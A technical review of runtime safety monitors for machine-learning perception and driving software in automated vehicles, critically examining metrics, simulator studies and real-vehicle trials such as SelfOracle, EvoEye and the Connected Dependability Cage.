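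The rule for picking the best threshold can also fail badly. Dang and colleagues first picked thresholds using the F1 score, a common measure that combines the share of errors caught (recall) with the share of alarms that are correct (precision). In 116 of 864 runs, the threshold picked this way rejected every test image.

For example, suppose the network is wrong on 90 of 100 tuning images. A monitor that rejects all 100 is useless, but it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.9, which gives an excellent F1 score of 0.95. Dang and colleagues tried two remedies, balancing the numbers of right and wrong answers before tuning and using the geometric mean of the recall and the share of correct answers that the monitor accepts. This mean is zero for a monitor that rejects everything.

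Balanced F1 scores produced more cautious monitors, and the geometric mean produced monitors that rejected fewer good answers. The choice between them depends on the consequences of missed errors and false alarms, which cannot be determined from an image collection.

### Measuring benefit and cost together

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that make the trade-off explicit. They assign the system one score for safety and another for useful operation, and compare the averages:

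Safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it

Residual hazard = safety with perfect perception − safety with the monitor

Availability cost = useful operation without the monitor − useful operation with it

In the simplest version, every image counts equally, and the safety gain is the share of all images on which the model is wrong and the monitor raises an alarm. The residual hazard is the share on which the model is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm. The availability cost is the share on which the model is right but the monitor rejects its answer.

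Suppose a detector is wrong on 100 of 1,000 images, and a monitor flags 60 of those errors and 90 of the 900 correct results. The safety gain is 0.06, the residual hazard 0.04 and the availability cost 0.09. A monitor that flagged 150 images at random would, on average, catch 15 errors and reject 135 correct results, for a safety gain of 0.015 and an availability cost of 0.135, so the first monitor is clearly better than chance.

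A monitor is always worth comparing with random alarms, because a safety gain on its own could easily be mistaken for a benefit. In one demonstration, Guerin and colleagues reported a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154 for a monitor based on a small network's activations. The network was wrong on 32.5% of the images, so these figures mean that the monitor flagged 23% of the errors and 23% of the correct answers, just as random alarms at the same rate would. They built this monitor to illustrate the measures and did not claim it was a good one.

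### A readable monitor for street scenes

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, applied these measures to the BDD100K driving images. They wanted a monitor whose decisions an engineer could understand. The monitor uses eight features of each image, including the weather, road type, time of day, brightness and contrast.

The monitor learned ten groups of similar conditions, and a rule for each, from 6,127 images. A rule has the form "if the conditions resemble this example, expect the detector to be reliable". The match is fuzzy, meaning an image can belong to a group to a greater or lesser degree. The rules predicted errors for dark city streets on clear nights and for city streets on overcast days. Salvi and colleagues used the rules to write an operational design domain (ODD) that excludes both groups.

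They then tested the fuzzy monitor on other images from the collection, alongside three standard types of classifier and random alarms. The last two columns of the table convert the published results into shares:

| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Detector errors flagged | Good results flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 | 51% | 39% |
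| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.290 | 0.208 | 39% | 40% |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 | 47% | 35% |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 | 7% | 9% |
| Fuzzy | 0.018 | 0.397 | 0.014 | 4% | 2% |

According to the paper's abstract, the fuzzy monitor increased safety more than the existing monitors while maintaining availability. It did maintain availability, because it hardly ever raises an alarm, but its safety gain was the smallest of the five monitors tested.

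The residual hazard of 0.397 means that the detector still missed something, with no alarm, in about four images out of ten. There were therefore many more misses to catch, although Salvi and colleagues attribute the small gain to the restricted ODD, which they say left little room for improvement.

Another problem with the results is that the sum of safety gain and residual hazard varies from 0.40 to 0.47 in the table. It should equal the detector's error rate, which does not depend on the monitor. The rates for the fuzzy monitor and the decision tree are consistent with whole numbers of images out of 2,626, the full validation set, while those for the naive Bayes classifier and the neural network are consistent with a total of about 2,290, roughly the number inside the ODD. The safety gains are therefore not strictly comparable, but the shares of errors flagged are, because the total number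 of images cancels out. The random monitor's results are also odd, since random alarms should flag errors and good results at the same rate.

In a second test, Salvi and colleagues counted only errors that could make the car hit a stopped vehicle ahead. The fuzzy monitor's safety gain was zero, and its rates correspond to 13 images with such errors, none of which it flagged. The neural network seems to have flagged 11 of the 13, but it rejected so many harmless images that its availability cost was 0.77. A monitor that misses all 13 could still have a true detection rate of up to about 25%, so this test can't rank the monitors reliably.

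The fuzzy method's readable rules may help engineers write and review an ODD, but the method has not yet been shown to have a useful effect on safety as a runtime monitor.

### A monitor trained on degraded speed signs

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*, trained a monitor to recognise conditions in which a sign classifier performs badly. They started with 4,110 photographs of German speed-limit signs, of which the classifier read 98% correctly. They added artificial haze and blur, each at five levels, including none. For haze, they mixed every pixel x with a fixed colour C:

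x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

A larger ε means thicker haze. The 25 combinations of haze and blur gave 102,750 images in all.

Vardal and colleagues measured the classifier's accuracy on each combination and gave every image in that combination the same label. The label was "operate normally" if accuracy was at least 70%, "limit the speed" if it was 40% to 70%, and "stop driving automatically" if it was lower. Fifteen combinations received the first label, seven the second and three the third. The researchers then trained a second network to predict the label from the image, and its predictions were correct 92% of the time. Always predicting "operate normally" would have been correct 60% of the time.

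The 92% is probably too high for new signs. Vardal and colleagues shuffled the degraded images before dividing them into training and test sets. Each photograph existed in 25 versions, so almost every sign in the test set had also appeared in training with a different amount of haze or blur. Both sets also had the same levels of haze and blur. To find out how the monitor would perform on the road, they would need to test it on new signs and in real fog, which is seldom uniform across an image. They describe the experiments as initial and plan to use more realistic degradation.

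The labels also limit what the monitor can detect. If the classifier reads 75% of the signs correctly at some level of haze, every image at that level has the label "operate normally", including the quarter that it misreads. The monitor therefore estimates how bad the conditions are, but cannot detect that the classifier has misread a 30 sign as 80. That makes it suitable for lowering the car's speed over seconds or minutes, but not for rejecting individual readings.

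### Three monitors in a row on a landing approach

An aviation study gives a useful comparison because it separates different reasons for rejecting an image. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, used a detector that finds the runway in pictures from an approaching aircraft. Their software applies three monitors in turn:

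1. The first checks the aircraft's position and angles against the ODD, which describes a normal landing approach.
2. The second compares the brightness, saturation, edges and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) of the image with the training data.
3. The third checks the detector's activations after it has processed the image, using boxes similar to those of Outside-the-Box.

The order saves computing time, since the detector doesn't process images that either of the first two monitors has rejected. But false alarms accumulate: if the check on each of the four image properties in the second monitor wrongly rejects 1% of ordinary pictures, that monitor can wrongly reject up to 4%, and the third monitor adds its own false alarms.

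Dario and colleagues trained the detector on synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They split the data by runway because pictures of the same runway are so alike that a random split would leak information into the test set, as probably happened with the speed signs. They also made 15 degraded copies of the test set, with fog, blur, noise and changes in brightness.

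Dario and colleagues score the monitors on safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost. They count the detector as wrong on an image if it misses the runway or reports one that isn't there. That rule is reasonable when each image contains one runway, but it would not work well for street images. If a detector had a 95% chance of finding each of thirty objects, independently of the others, it would miss at least one object in 79% of images. The rule would also treat a missed pedestrian in the road like a missed parked car in the distance.

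The ODD for the first monitor required clear daylight, but the data contained no weather information, so the monitor checked only the aircraft's position and angles. An image with added fog passed as easily as a clear one. An ADS whose ODD is defined by rainfall and visibility has to measure both on board, or its ODD monitor will have the same gap.

### False alarms in an hour of driving

Researchers often report how many errors a monitor misses when its threshold accepts 95% of correct results. Dang and colleagues describe this as a common standard in the literature. It sounds strict, but it means that the monitor rejects 5% of good results. A camera that supplies ten frames a second produces 36,000 frames an hour, and if nearly all of them are good, the monitor raises

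36,000 × 0.05 = 1,800 false alarms an hour,

or one every two seconds.

Most of the alarms would also be false. If the detector makes an important error in one frame out of 1,000 and the monitor catches 80% of these errors, the monitor would raise about 29 correct alarms and 1,800 false ones in an hour, so less than 2% of alarms would be correct. Neither a car nor a remote operator could sensibly brake for every alarm. To limit false alarms to one an hour, the monitor could reject only about 0.003% of good frames.

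Vardal and colleagues suggest requiring several high-risk images before the monitor gives a warning. The table shows what this does if the car travels at 50 km/h, the monitor flags 5% of good frames and 80% of bad ones, and every frame is independent of the others. The distance is the average that the car covers between the first bad frame and the warning:

| Flagged frames in a row needed for a warning | False warnings an hour | Distance before the warning |
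|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 0.3 m |
| 3 | about 4 | 5.2 m |
| 5 | about 0.01 | 12.9 m |

With a five-frame filter, false warnings almost disappear, but the car travels about 13 metres before it reacts, slightly more than the 12 metres it needs to stop when braking at 8 m/s². Such a filter could be acceptable for deciding to slow down in fog, but would often be too slow for a pedestrian who has just stepped off the kerb.

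The figures understate how often false warnings occur, because consecutive frames are not independent. If the 1,800 false alarms came in runs of 20 frames, there would be 90 runs an hour, and each would get past the five-frame filter. To measure how well a filter works, researchers need labelled video from many drives, and they should count separate episodes as well as frames.

The same dependence affects missed objects. Salvi and colleagues describe a tracking program that loses a stopped car after nine missed frames in a row, and calculate that five more would lead to a crash. In their safety argument, they put the rate of misperceptions at about 23% and cautiously assume that every dangerous one causes a crash. For a detector that missed the stopped car in 23% of frames, the chance of 14 misses in a row would be about one in a billion if the misses were independent, but 23% if whatever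 hid the car in the first frame also hid it in the next 13. The real figure lies between these extremes, and tests on single images cannot narrow it down.

### Hazards that are missing from the labels

A labelled image collection contains only the conditions that someone photographed or thought to add. Most tests use artificial blur, noise, haze or brightness changes because these are easy to produce in quantity. A good result shows that the monitor can handle those changes at the strengths the researchers chose. It does not provide a failure rate for an overturned lorry or a reflection nobody has considered, and more photographs of ordinary streets would not provide one either. Dang and colleagues' results make this limitation more serious, since even the threshold depends on having examples of the threat.

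The labels can also be incomplete. If the person who labelled an image overlooked a pedestrian in the shadows, a correct detection of her counts as false, and a monitor that flags the image counts as having caught an error.

### What the car does with the alarm

In tests on labelled images, each alarm is scored as a decision about one image, but on the road an alarm can change everything that follows. Guerin and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated emergency brake that stops the car whenever it detects a pedestrian in the danger area or the monitor raises an alarm. For the same 53 runs, the availability cost was 0.065 when counted frame by frame and 0.800 when counted by how long the car could keep driving.

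The difference arises because the first alarm ended the drive. Each run had 220 frames, so a single false alarm at frame 20 would cost the 200 frames that followed. The frame score counts it as one error. The simulation is harsher than real traffic, where a car could slow down briefly and continue, but a count of wrong frames would be misleading there too. (The safety results were also less favourable when they counted accidents, as the monitor prevented half of them.)

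A false alarm can also reduce safety. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for drones that have to make an emergency landing in a city. The software proposes several landing areas in a photograph, and the monitor rejects those that appear to contain a road or a building. It rejected about 80% of the unsafe areas. But when the researchers scored the place where the drone would come down, the monitor removed only about a third of the hazard. It had sometimes rejected the only good landing area, and the drone then had to open its parachute and drop wherever it was.

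## Simulation experiments with the monitor in the driving loop

In a closed-loop simulation, an alarm that makes the car brake also changes the images that follow, so researchers can count avoided crashes instead of correct alarms.

An alarm can prevent a crash only if it leaves enough time to brake. At 30 mph (48 km/h), a car has to start braking about 0.8 seconds before it would otherwise crash if it brakes at 8 m/s², and about 1.7 seconds before if it brakes at 4 m/s².

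In many papers that use a simulator, the driving network steers the simulated car, and the researchers run the monitor only afterwards, on a recording of the drive. This can show how early an alarm comes, but not whether the alarm would have helped.

### SelfOracle

Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019), in *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, introduced SelfOracle, a monitor for networks that turn a camera image into a steering angle. Nobody can say exactly what the right angle is for a single image, so the paper defines a failure by its outcome: the car leaves the road or hits something. SelfOracle tries to predict this in four steps:

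1. Engineers train an autoencoder on images from ordinary sunny driving.
2. They measure how much each rebuilt image differs from the original, as the average squared difference between pixels.
3. They fit a gamma distribution, a skewed bell curve for positive numbers, to these errors. They then set the threshold so that a chosen share of ordinary errors, such as 5%, lies above it.
4. During the drive, the monitor averages the error over recent frames and raises an alarm when the average exceeds the threshold.

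The test used a simple driving simulator from the online school Udacity. Three driving networks each drove three tracks in eight conditions, which gave 72 drives. The networks had been trained only in sunshine, and the simulator added darkness, rain, snow and fog that grew and faded over a minute. Stocco and colleagues cut the recordings into windows of about three seconds. They credited the monitor with predicting a failure if it raised an alarm in the window that ended more than four seconds before the failure.

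| Threshold set for | Failures predicted | Safe windows flagged, altered conditions | Safe windows flagged, ordinary conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% false alarms | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| 1% false alarms | 56% | 5.2% | 0.2% |

The paper's introduction gives a false-alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77%, but the rate in its results is 4.6%. With three-second windows, that is roughly 55 false alarms an hour in good weather. The stricter threshold gives two or three an hour but misses almost half the failures. DeepRoad, an earlier method that compares image features with a sample of the training images, predicted only 33% of failures at the looser threshold.

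SelfOracle predicted failures almost as well six seconds ahead as it did closer to the failure. Stocco and colleagues warn that this may be because their simulated weather worsened gradually, so signs of trouble appeared early. They left the car's response to alarms for future work, so no alarm in this study slowed a car.

### Disagreement between networks

SelfOracle analyses only the images, so it has little basis for predicting a failure when the images are ordinary but the driving network is bad. Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, compared it with monitors that measure a network's uncertainty. The most successful was a deep ensemble, in which engineers train several copies of the driving network on the same data from different random starting points, give each copy the same image, and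 calculate how much their steering angles vary.

For example, suppose five copies give angles of 4, 5, 5, 6 and 5 degrees. The average is 5 and the variance is 0.4. On another image they give −6, 2, 5, 11 and 13 degrees. The average is still 5, so the car would steer the same way, but the variance is 46.

The comparison covered 265 failures in the Udacity simulator. Some happened in altered weather, and others in sunshine with networks that earlier researchers had deliberately made faulty. The baselines also included ThirdEye, which uses maps of the image regions that influenced the steering.

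| Monitor | Failures predicted 1 s ahead | 2 s ahead | 3 s ahead | Alarms that were correct, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100% | 99% | 84% | 96% |
| Ensemble of 5 networks | 100% | 97% | 84% | 78% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 32 runs | 98% | 95% | 83% | 37% |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 60% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% | 24% |

With the faulty networks, SelfOracle predicted 57% of failures on average and the five-network ensemble 92%. The recordings came from earlier work in which networks outside the ensemble steered, so the ensemble does not seem to have measured the faulty network's uncertainty. It probably reacted to unusual views of the road as the car drifted towards the edge.

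Precision, the share of alarms that were correct, is also hard to interpret. In the methods section, Grewal and colleagues say they counted false alarms only on ordinary sunny drives, which would not penalise a monitor for flagging a whole rainy lap that the car completed safely. But in the results they report measuring precision in altered conditions. They did not let the alarms control the car.

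The ensemble of five took only 2.5 milliseconds per image because each network is tiny by current standards. Five copies of a large end-to-end driving model would require much more computation.

*Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Sharifi, 2024) describes a monitor that directly predicts a safety measure, such as the car's distance from the centre of its lane, and raises an alarm if the forecast crosses a limit. The monitor suits a carmaker that buys a driving network from a supplier and has no access to the network's training data or internal activations.

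### EvoEye

The cars in the Udacity studies only had to stay in their lane. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) tested a monitor on a complete ADS, Baidu's Apollo, driving in traffic in the CARLA simulator. Apollo had to detect the other vehicles from simulated sensor data, so its perception errors were part of the test.

EvoEye's monitor is a small network that reads the messages from Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control software over the last five frames, about a quarter of a second. It gives a score between 0 and 1 for the risk of a collision within three seconds. Its training labels came from the simulator, with a frame counted as dangerous if a crash followed within three seconds.

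The drives came from two logical scenarios, which are templates with adjustable settings. The highway template has 20 settings, which control the positions, speeds and timing of six other vehicles as they follow, overtake, cut in and brake. The junction template has 10 settings, and in it Apollo crosses without protected right of way while five other vehicles turn or cross.

The baselines were time to collision (TTC), the RSS distance rule and an autoencoder similar to SelfOracle's that reads Apollo's messages instead of images. The table shows the results with thresholds that Cheng and colleagues chose to flag 5% of safe frames:

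| Monitor | Highway: dangerous frames flagged | Highway: flags that were correct | Junction: dangerous frames flagged | Junction: flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 0% | 0% | 35.0% | 51.3% |
| RSS | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 40.5% |
| Autoencoder | 11.1% | 5.7% | 23.4% | 32.6% |
| EvoEye before retraining | 48.9% | 21.7% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
| EvoEye after retraining | 56.4% | 24.8% | 75.0% | 68.5% |

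EvoEye is clearly the best of these at separating dangerous frames from safe ones. The results for whole drives are less convincing. Before retraining, it flagged at least one frame in all 25 highway drives that ended in a crash and in 98 of the 99 at the junction. But the published precision figures imply that it also flagged most of the drives that ended safely:

| Threshold and rule | Highway crashes flagged | Safe highway drives flagged | Junction crashes flagged | Safe junction drives flagged |
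|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, one frame | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 | 98 of 99 | 26 of 33 |
| 5%, three frames in a row | 25 of 25 | 39 of 50 | 91 of 99 | 18 of 33 |
| 1%, one frame | 21 of 25 | 30 of 50 | 64 of 99 | 4 of 33 |
| 1%, three frames in a row | 16 of 25 | 19 of 50 | 55 of 99 | 2 of 33 |

These drives lasted less than half a minute on average. Three quarters of the junction drives ended in a crash, so a monitor that flagged every drive would reach an F1 score of 86%. TTC flagged every drive and got that score, while EvoEye scored 88%.

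Crashes are far rarer on real roads. If one junction crossing in 10,000 ended in a crash (an invented figure) and the monitor kept the rates in the third row, it would give about 1,900 false warnings for every correct one.

The median warning came 4.2 seconds before the crash on the highway and 2.8 seconds before it at the junction, which would be useful. However, the training labels mark frames as dangerous only in the last three seconds before a crash, so at least half of the highway warnings began in frames labelled safe. Some of these may be real predictions, but a monitor that flags 42 of 50 safe drives will also, by chance, flag some drives that end in a crash.

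The retraining is the new idea in EvoEye, and it works as a loop:

1. The software picks a drive it has already simulated and looks at others with similar settings.
2. It calculates the monitor's average error on each of them, (1/n) Σ |ŷᵢ − yᵢ|. Here n is the number of frames, ŷᵢ is the risk score for frame i, and yᵢ is 1 if a crash followed within three seconds and 0 otherwise.
3. If the errors are large or vary a lot, it probably creates a new drive with similar settings. Otherwise, it is more likely to choose settings from anywhere in the template.
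4. It simulates the new drive and adds it to the training data. After every 20 new drives, it retrains the monitor and recalculates the errors.

The loop ran for six hours per scenario. At the junction, the share of dangerous frames flagged rose from 64.8% to 75.0%. Six hours of randomly chosen drives raised it to 69.5%, so nearly half the gain came from having more data. On the highway, random drives lowered the share from 48.9% to 42.6%. More data of the same kind shouldn't make a monitor worse, so this drop suggests that results from 25 crashes are noisy, even though Cheng and colleagues ran each experiment three times.

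Step 2 requires knowing whether a crash followed, so the loop should run in the simulator, before release or between software updates. Although the simulator was closed-loop, the researchers only scored the alarms. No warning made Apollo brake, so the study does not show how many of the 124 crashes EvoEye would have prevented, or how many new ones its false alarms would have caused.

### A monitor that overrides the planner

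Tsai and Hariri let their monitor intervene in highway-env, a much simpler simulator than CARLA, with a planner that follows written rules. They injected faults into the planner's commands, such as skipping a checkpoint. The monitor predicts several steps ahead, and if a command would risk a collision or make the trip impossible to finish, it substitutes slower, cautious lane-following.

Over 108 trips with each configuration, the share of successful trips rose from 0.44 without a monitor to 0.73 with the monitor. A simpler monitor, which checked only the current state, detected 41% of the faults and intervened about 30 times a trip, but success stayed at 0.44 because its alarms came too late to prevent failures.

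The same thing happened when Tsai and Hariri changed how far ahead their own monitor looked:

| Steps predicted | Detection rate | Interventions per trip | Successful trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 16.8 | 52% |
| 2 | 94% | 15.4 | 54% |
| 4 | 86% | 5.2 | 72% |
| 8 | 75% | 5.5 | 73% |

The setting with the highest detection rate performed worst in the driving loop. This is the study's best argument for closed-loop testing, because scoring alarms alone would not have revealed it.

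The monitor intervened in all 30 trips that still failed, and 24 of those trips breached basic driving-safety limits, such as the distance to other vehicles. The comparison between configurations does not list such breaches, so it is unclear whether the interventions made them more or less common. In the false-alarm test, the monitor rejected 8% of acceptable commands with four steps, but the published averages appear to come from only six fault-free trips per setting.

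A pilot test with a learned driving policy gave a similar improvement, from 0.28 to 0.75 over 36 trips. Both tests injected only the kinds of faults that the monitor had been written to check for.

### When more training weakens the monitor

Makers retrain their driving networks often. It would be convenient to measure once what share of potential crashes the monitor prevents, called its coverage, and reuse that figure for every new version:

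crash rate with monitor = crash rate without it × (1 − coverage)

Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested whether a monitor's coverage stays the same as the driving network is trained. They trained an end-to-end driving network in CARLA by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) and saved it at five stages. Their monitor, conventional software with its own lidar, braked when an object ahead was too close for the car's speed.

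The researchers combined 150 trips with four levels of traffic and four random seeds to make 2,400 scenarios. Each version of the network first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the same commands and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the crash, so that it faced the same hazard. If it could have braked earlier, a false alarm might have delayed the car and avoided the crash by accident.

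| Traffic | Version of the network | Crashes per km without monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Second | 0.50 | 76% | 0.120 |
| Default | Fifth | 0.29 | 57% | 0.125 |
| Twice the vehicles | Second | 0.69 | 75% | 0.173 |
| Twice the vehicles | Fifth | 0.51 | 60% | 0.204 |

The fifth version drove much better than the second, but when each was paired with the monitor, the fifth crashed slightly more often in default traffic and 18% more often with twice as many vehicles. The network had learned to avoid many of the situations that the monitor handled well, and a larger share of the remaining situations were too hard for the monitor. Averaged over all four traffic levels, reusing the second version's coverage would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre for the fifth, compared with the researchers' figure of 0.174.

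Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect can occur, and make no claim about how common it is. They trained one network once, and even its best version crashed every three or four kilometres in default traffic without the monitor. The monitor helped every version, but in this set-up braking wrongly couldn't cause a crash. One counterexample is still enough to show that a monitor's coverage figure can't be carried over to a new version of the network without testing the two together.

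An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. A network makes 1,000 dangerous errors per million kilometres. The monitor catches all of the 980 easy ones and misses half of the 20 hard ones. Retraining then removes 960 easy errors and no hard ones:

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Share the monitor misses | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 980 | 20 | 1% | 10 |
| After retraining | 20 | 20 | 25% | 10 |

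Before retraining, the monitor misses 1% of the network's dangerous errors, so it cuts them a hundredfold. Retraining reduces the network's errors by a factor of 25, but the car is no safer because the monitor misses a larger share of those that remain. An engineer who assumed the miss rate was still 1% would expect only 0.4 of the remaining 40 errors to go undetected. If all the failures that matter are hard ones, which the monitor misses 50% of the time, it only halves them.

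An error is often hard for the monitor to detect because its cause also affects the monitor. Thick fog, for example, can hide a pedestrian from the camera and weaken the lidar signal. All five networks in an ensemble may drive the car into an overturned lorry if none of their training images showed one, and the variance between their outputs will be low.

### Choosing the scenarios

| Study | Simulator | Driving software | Scenarios | Baseline | Did alarms change the drive? | Outcome |
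|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stocco and colleagues | Udacity | Three lane-keeping networks | 72 drives | DeepRoad | No | Predicted 77% of failures, flagged 4.6% of ordinary windows |
| Grewal and colleagues | Udacity | One lane-keeping design | More than 70 drives with 265 failures | SelfOracle, ThirdEye | No | Five-network ensemble predicted 84% of failures 3 s ahead |
| Cheng and colleagues | CARLA | Apollo | 207 test drives from two templates | TTC, RSS, autoencoder | No | Flagged 123 of 124 crashes and 68 of 83 safe drives |
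| Tsai and Hariri | highway-env | Rule-based planner with injected faults | 108 trips per configuration | No monitor, Simplex and three others | Yes | Successful trips rose from 44% to 73% |
| Terrosi and colleagues | CARLA | End-to-end network at five stages | 2,400 per stage | Same network without monitor | Yes, in the last 2 s | Coverage fell from 76% to 57% in default traffic |

How the test scenarios relate to the training data matters more than how many there are. EvoEye's training and test drives came from the same two templates, with settings drawn at random from the same ranges. The test shows that the monitor can cope with new speeds and gaps in a familiar situation, but not how it would perform at a roundabout. Training on the highway and testing at the junction would have been harder and more informative, but Cheng and colleagues report no such test. SelfOracle's test was stricter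 in this respect, because the monitor's training data included the same tracks but no rain, snow or fog.

The mix of scenarios also affects the averages. Suppose a monitor misses 20% of dangerous errors in sudden cut-ins and 2% elsewhere (invented figures). If half the errors in the test occur in cut-ins, it misses 11% overall. If cut-ins account for only 1% of such errors on the road, it misses about 2% there. Searching for difficult drives, as EvoEye does, is a sensible way to collect training data, but researchers have to reweight the results before estimating a rate for real traffic.

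Terrosi and colleagues ran every version on the same 2,400 scenarios, which makes the versions easy to compare. A maker that reused the same scenarios for years would gradually tune its network and monitor to them, so it would need new ones for each release, preferably chosen by people who had not worked on the monitor.

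## Trials on real vehicles and silent testing in traffic

To find out whether simulator results hold in the real world, researchers have to run the same driving software on a physical vehicle. A few groups have done this, mostly with very small vehicles.

### From the simulator to a physical car

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, tested three lane-keeping networks on a Donkey Car, a radio-controlled car one sixteenth of full size, and in a simulator where they had built a copy of the car and its 11-metre track. The networks drove a lap in both settings while software added fog, blur, noise and other disturbances to the camera images. Over 285 combinations of network and disturbance, the outcome was equally severe in both settings in 58%, worse on the physical car in 27% and worse in the simulator in 15%.

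Passing in the simulator was therefore weak evidence that the physical car would pass. In 86 combinations the simulated car completed the lap without leaving the track, and in 25 of these the physical car failed. Some of the gap may come from differences between the networks rather than from the simulator, because the researchers trained separate copies of each network for the two settings.

They also used Monte Carlo dropout to measure the networks' uncertainty, which some runtime monitors use to raise alarms. Uncertainty was generally higher on the physical car, so a threshold tuned in the simulator would probably give more false alarms on the road. The simulated uncertainty was still useful for deciding what to retest. If the researchers had repeated only the more uncertain half of the 86 passes on the physical car, they would have found 21 of the 25 failures. The four they would have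 missed were all severe. The paper reports these as 5% of all 86 passes, but they are 19% of the 21 severe failures.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, kept the driving software the same and changed only the test set-up. They compared an end-to-end network that used a camera with a modular system that detected obstacles by lidar. Besides full simulation and full reality, they tried two mixtures. In one, the physical car drove on simulated sensor data. In the other, it drove on real sensor data into which software had inserted virtual objects. On an easy course nothing failed in any set-up. The table shows how many runs failed on a harder course and in an unfamiliar room:

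| Driving system and course | Simulation | Physical car, simulated sensor data | Physical car, virtual objects in real data | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, harder course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, harder course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

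On the harder course, an engineer relying on the simulator would have chosen the modular system, which was the worse of the two in reality. *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing* (2026) calls this a "performance flip". The ranking of two monitors compared only in simulation could also reverse in reality.

The modular system's failures came from perception. When Lambertenghi and colleagues gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles, the system completed all eight runs on the physical car. There were few runs, but this check makes the explanation convincing. It also suggests that simulation is least reliable for perception, which is the part of the system that perception monitors are supposed to check.

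In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) compared simulations with track tests of a full-size Lincoln MKZ running Baidu's Apollo software at a closed site in California. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian dummy crossed the road, hesitated and moved on. The researchers simulated 1,294 versions and chose seven to repeat on the track. They called a run unsafe if the centres of the car and the dummy came within 2.5 metres of each other.

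Two of the seven versions had been unsafe in the simulator, and five of their eight track runs were also unsafe. In one of those five, the car hit the dummy after failing to detect it for at least a second. The other five versions had been safe in the simulator, and 14 of their 15 track runs were safe. In the remaining run, the car and the dummy came within 1.94 metres of each other, compared with 5.85 metres in the simulator.

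Repeats of the same test also differed a lot, with the smallest distance in one version ranging from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Some of this variation arose because a person started the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scene and another half day to do about 25 runs, which helps explain why such studies are rare and small.

The percentages from model cars should not be used as estimates for full-size cars. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies and point out that driving a scaled car does not by itself show that the results transfer to a full-size vehicle. They found that only 61 of the studies used more than one kind of measure, such as sensor data together with driving behaviour.

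### safeWahr: a monitor on a stationary model car

These comparisons tested driving software without a separate runtime monitor. A German research project, safeWahr, did put monitors on vehicles, starting with a model car one eighth of full size. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024), in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*, describe a monitor that compares the objects found by a camera network with those found by a lidar network:

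1. It calculates a region of interest around the car from quantities such as speed, steering angle and the size of the car.
2. It discards all objects outside this region.
3. It compares the remaining objects by class, distance, width and height.
4. It reports "consistent" if the objects match within set limits, and "inconsistent" if one of them still has no match after a time limit.

The car stood still on a laboratory track for all three test scenes. In two of them, only the lidar network could detect a wooden pedestrian. The monitor reported "consistent" when the pedestrian was outside the region and "inconsistent" when it was inside. In the third, both networks detected a traffic light, and the monitor reported "consistent". The monitor's rules require these outputs, so the test confirms that the program works as written. The paper gives no duration or number of repeats, and it leaves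 the car's response to future work.

A more revealing scene would have included a pedestrian inside the region whom neither network detects. Both lists would be empty, and the algorithm returns "consistent" for two empty lists. How often this would happen depends on how different the two networks are, and both used the same compact design, YOLO Nano. The lidar also supplied the distances for both lists, so a range error could shift both and leave them in agreement.

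### The Connected Dependability Cage

In *Connected Dependability Cage*, Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026) moved this check to a Volkswagen ID.3 and added a second monitor. The name refers to the whole architecture, which combines onboard monitors with a remote control centre.

The function monitor compares the object lists of several perception networks, as in the model car. The area it checks grows with the car's speed and braking distance. If one network disagrees with the majority, the software is supposed to ignore that network and drive on with the others. The test car had only two networks, one for the camera and one for the lidar, so there was no majority when they disagreed.

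The anomaly monitor uses autoencoders and related networks to detect scenes that differ from the training data. In the full design, an alarm switches the car to a simpler perception program that does not use machine learning. This program clusters lidar points and fits shapes to the clusters, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. The car can then continue with restrictions or perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as a controlled stop. An alarm from either monitor also starts a recording for later training.

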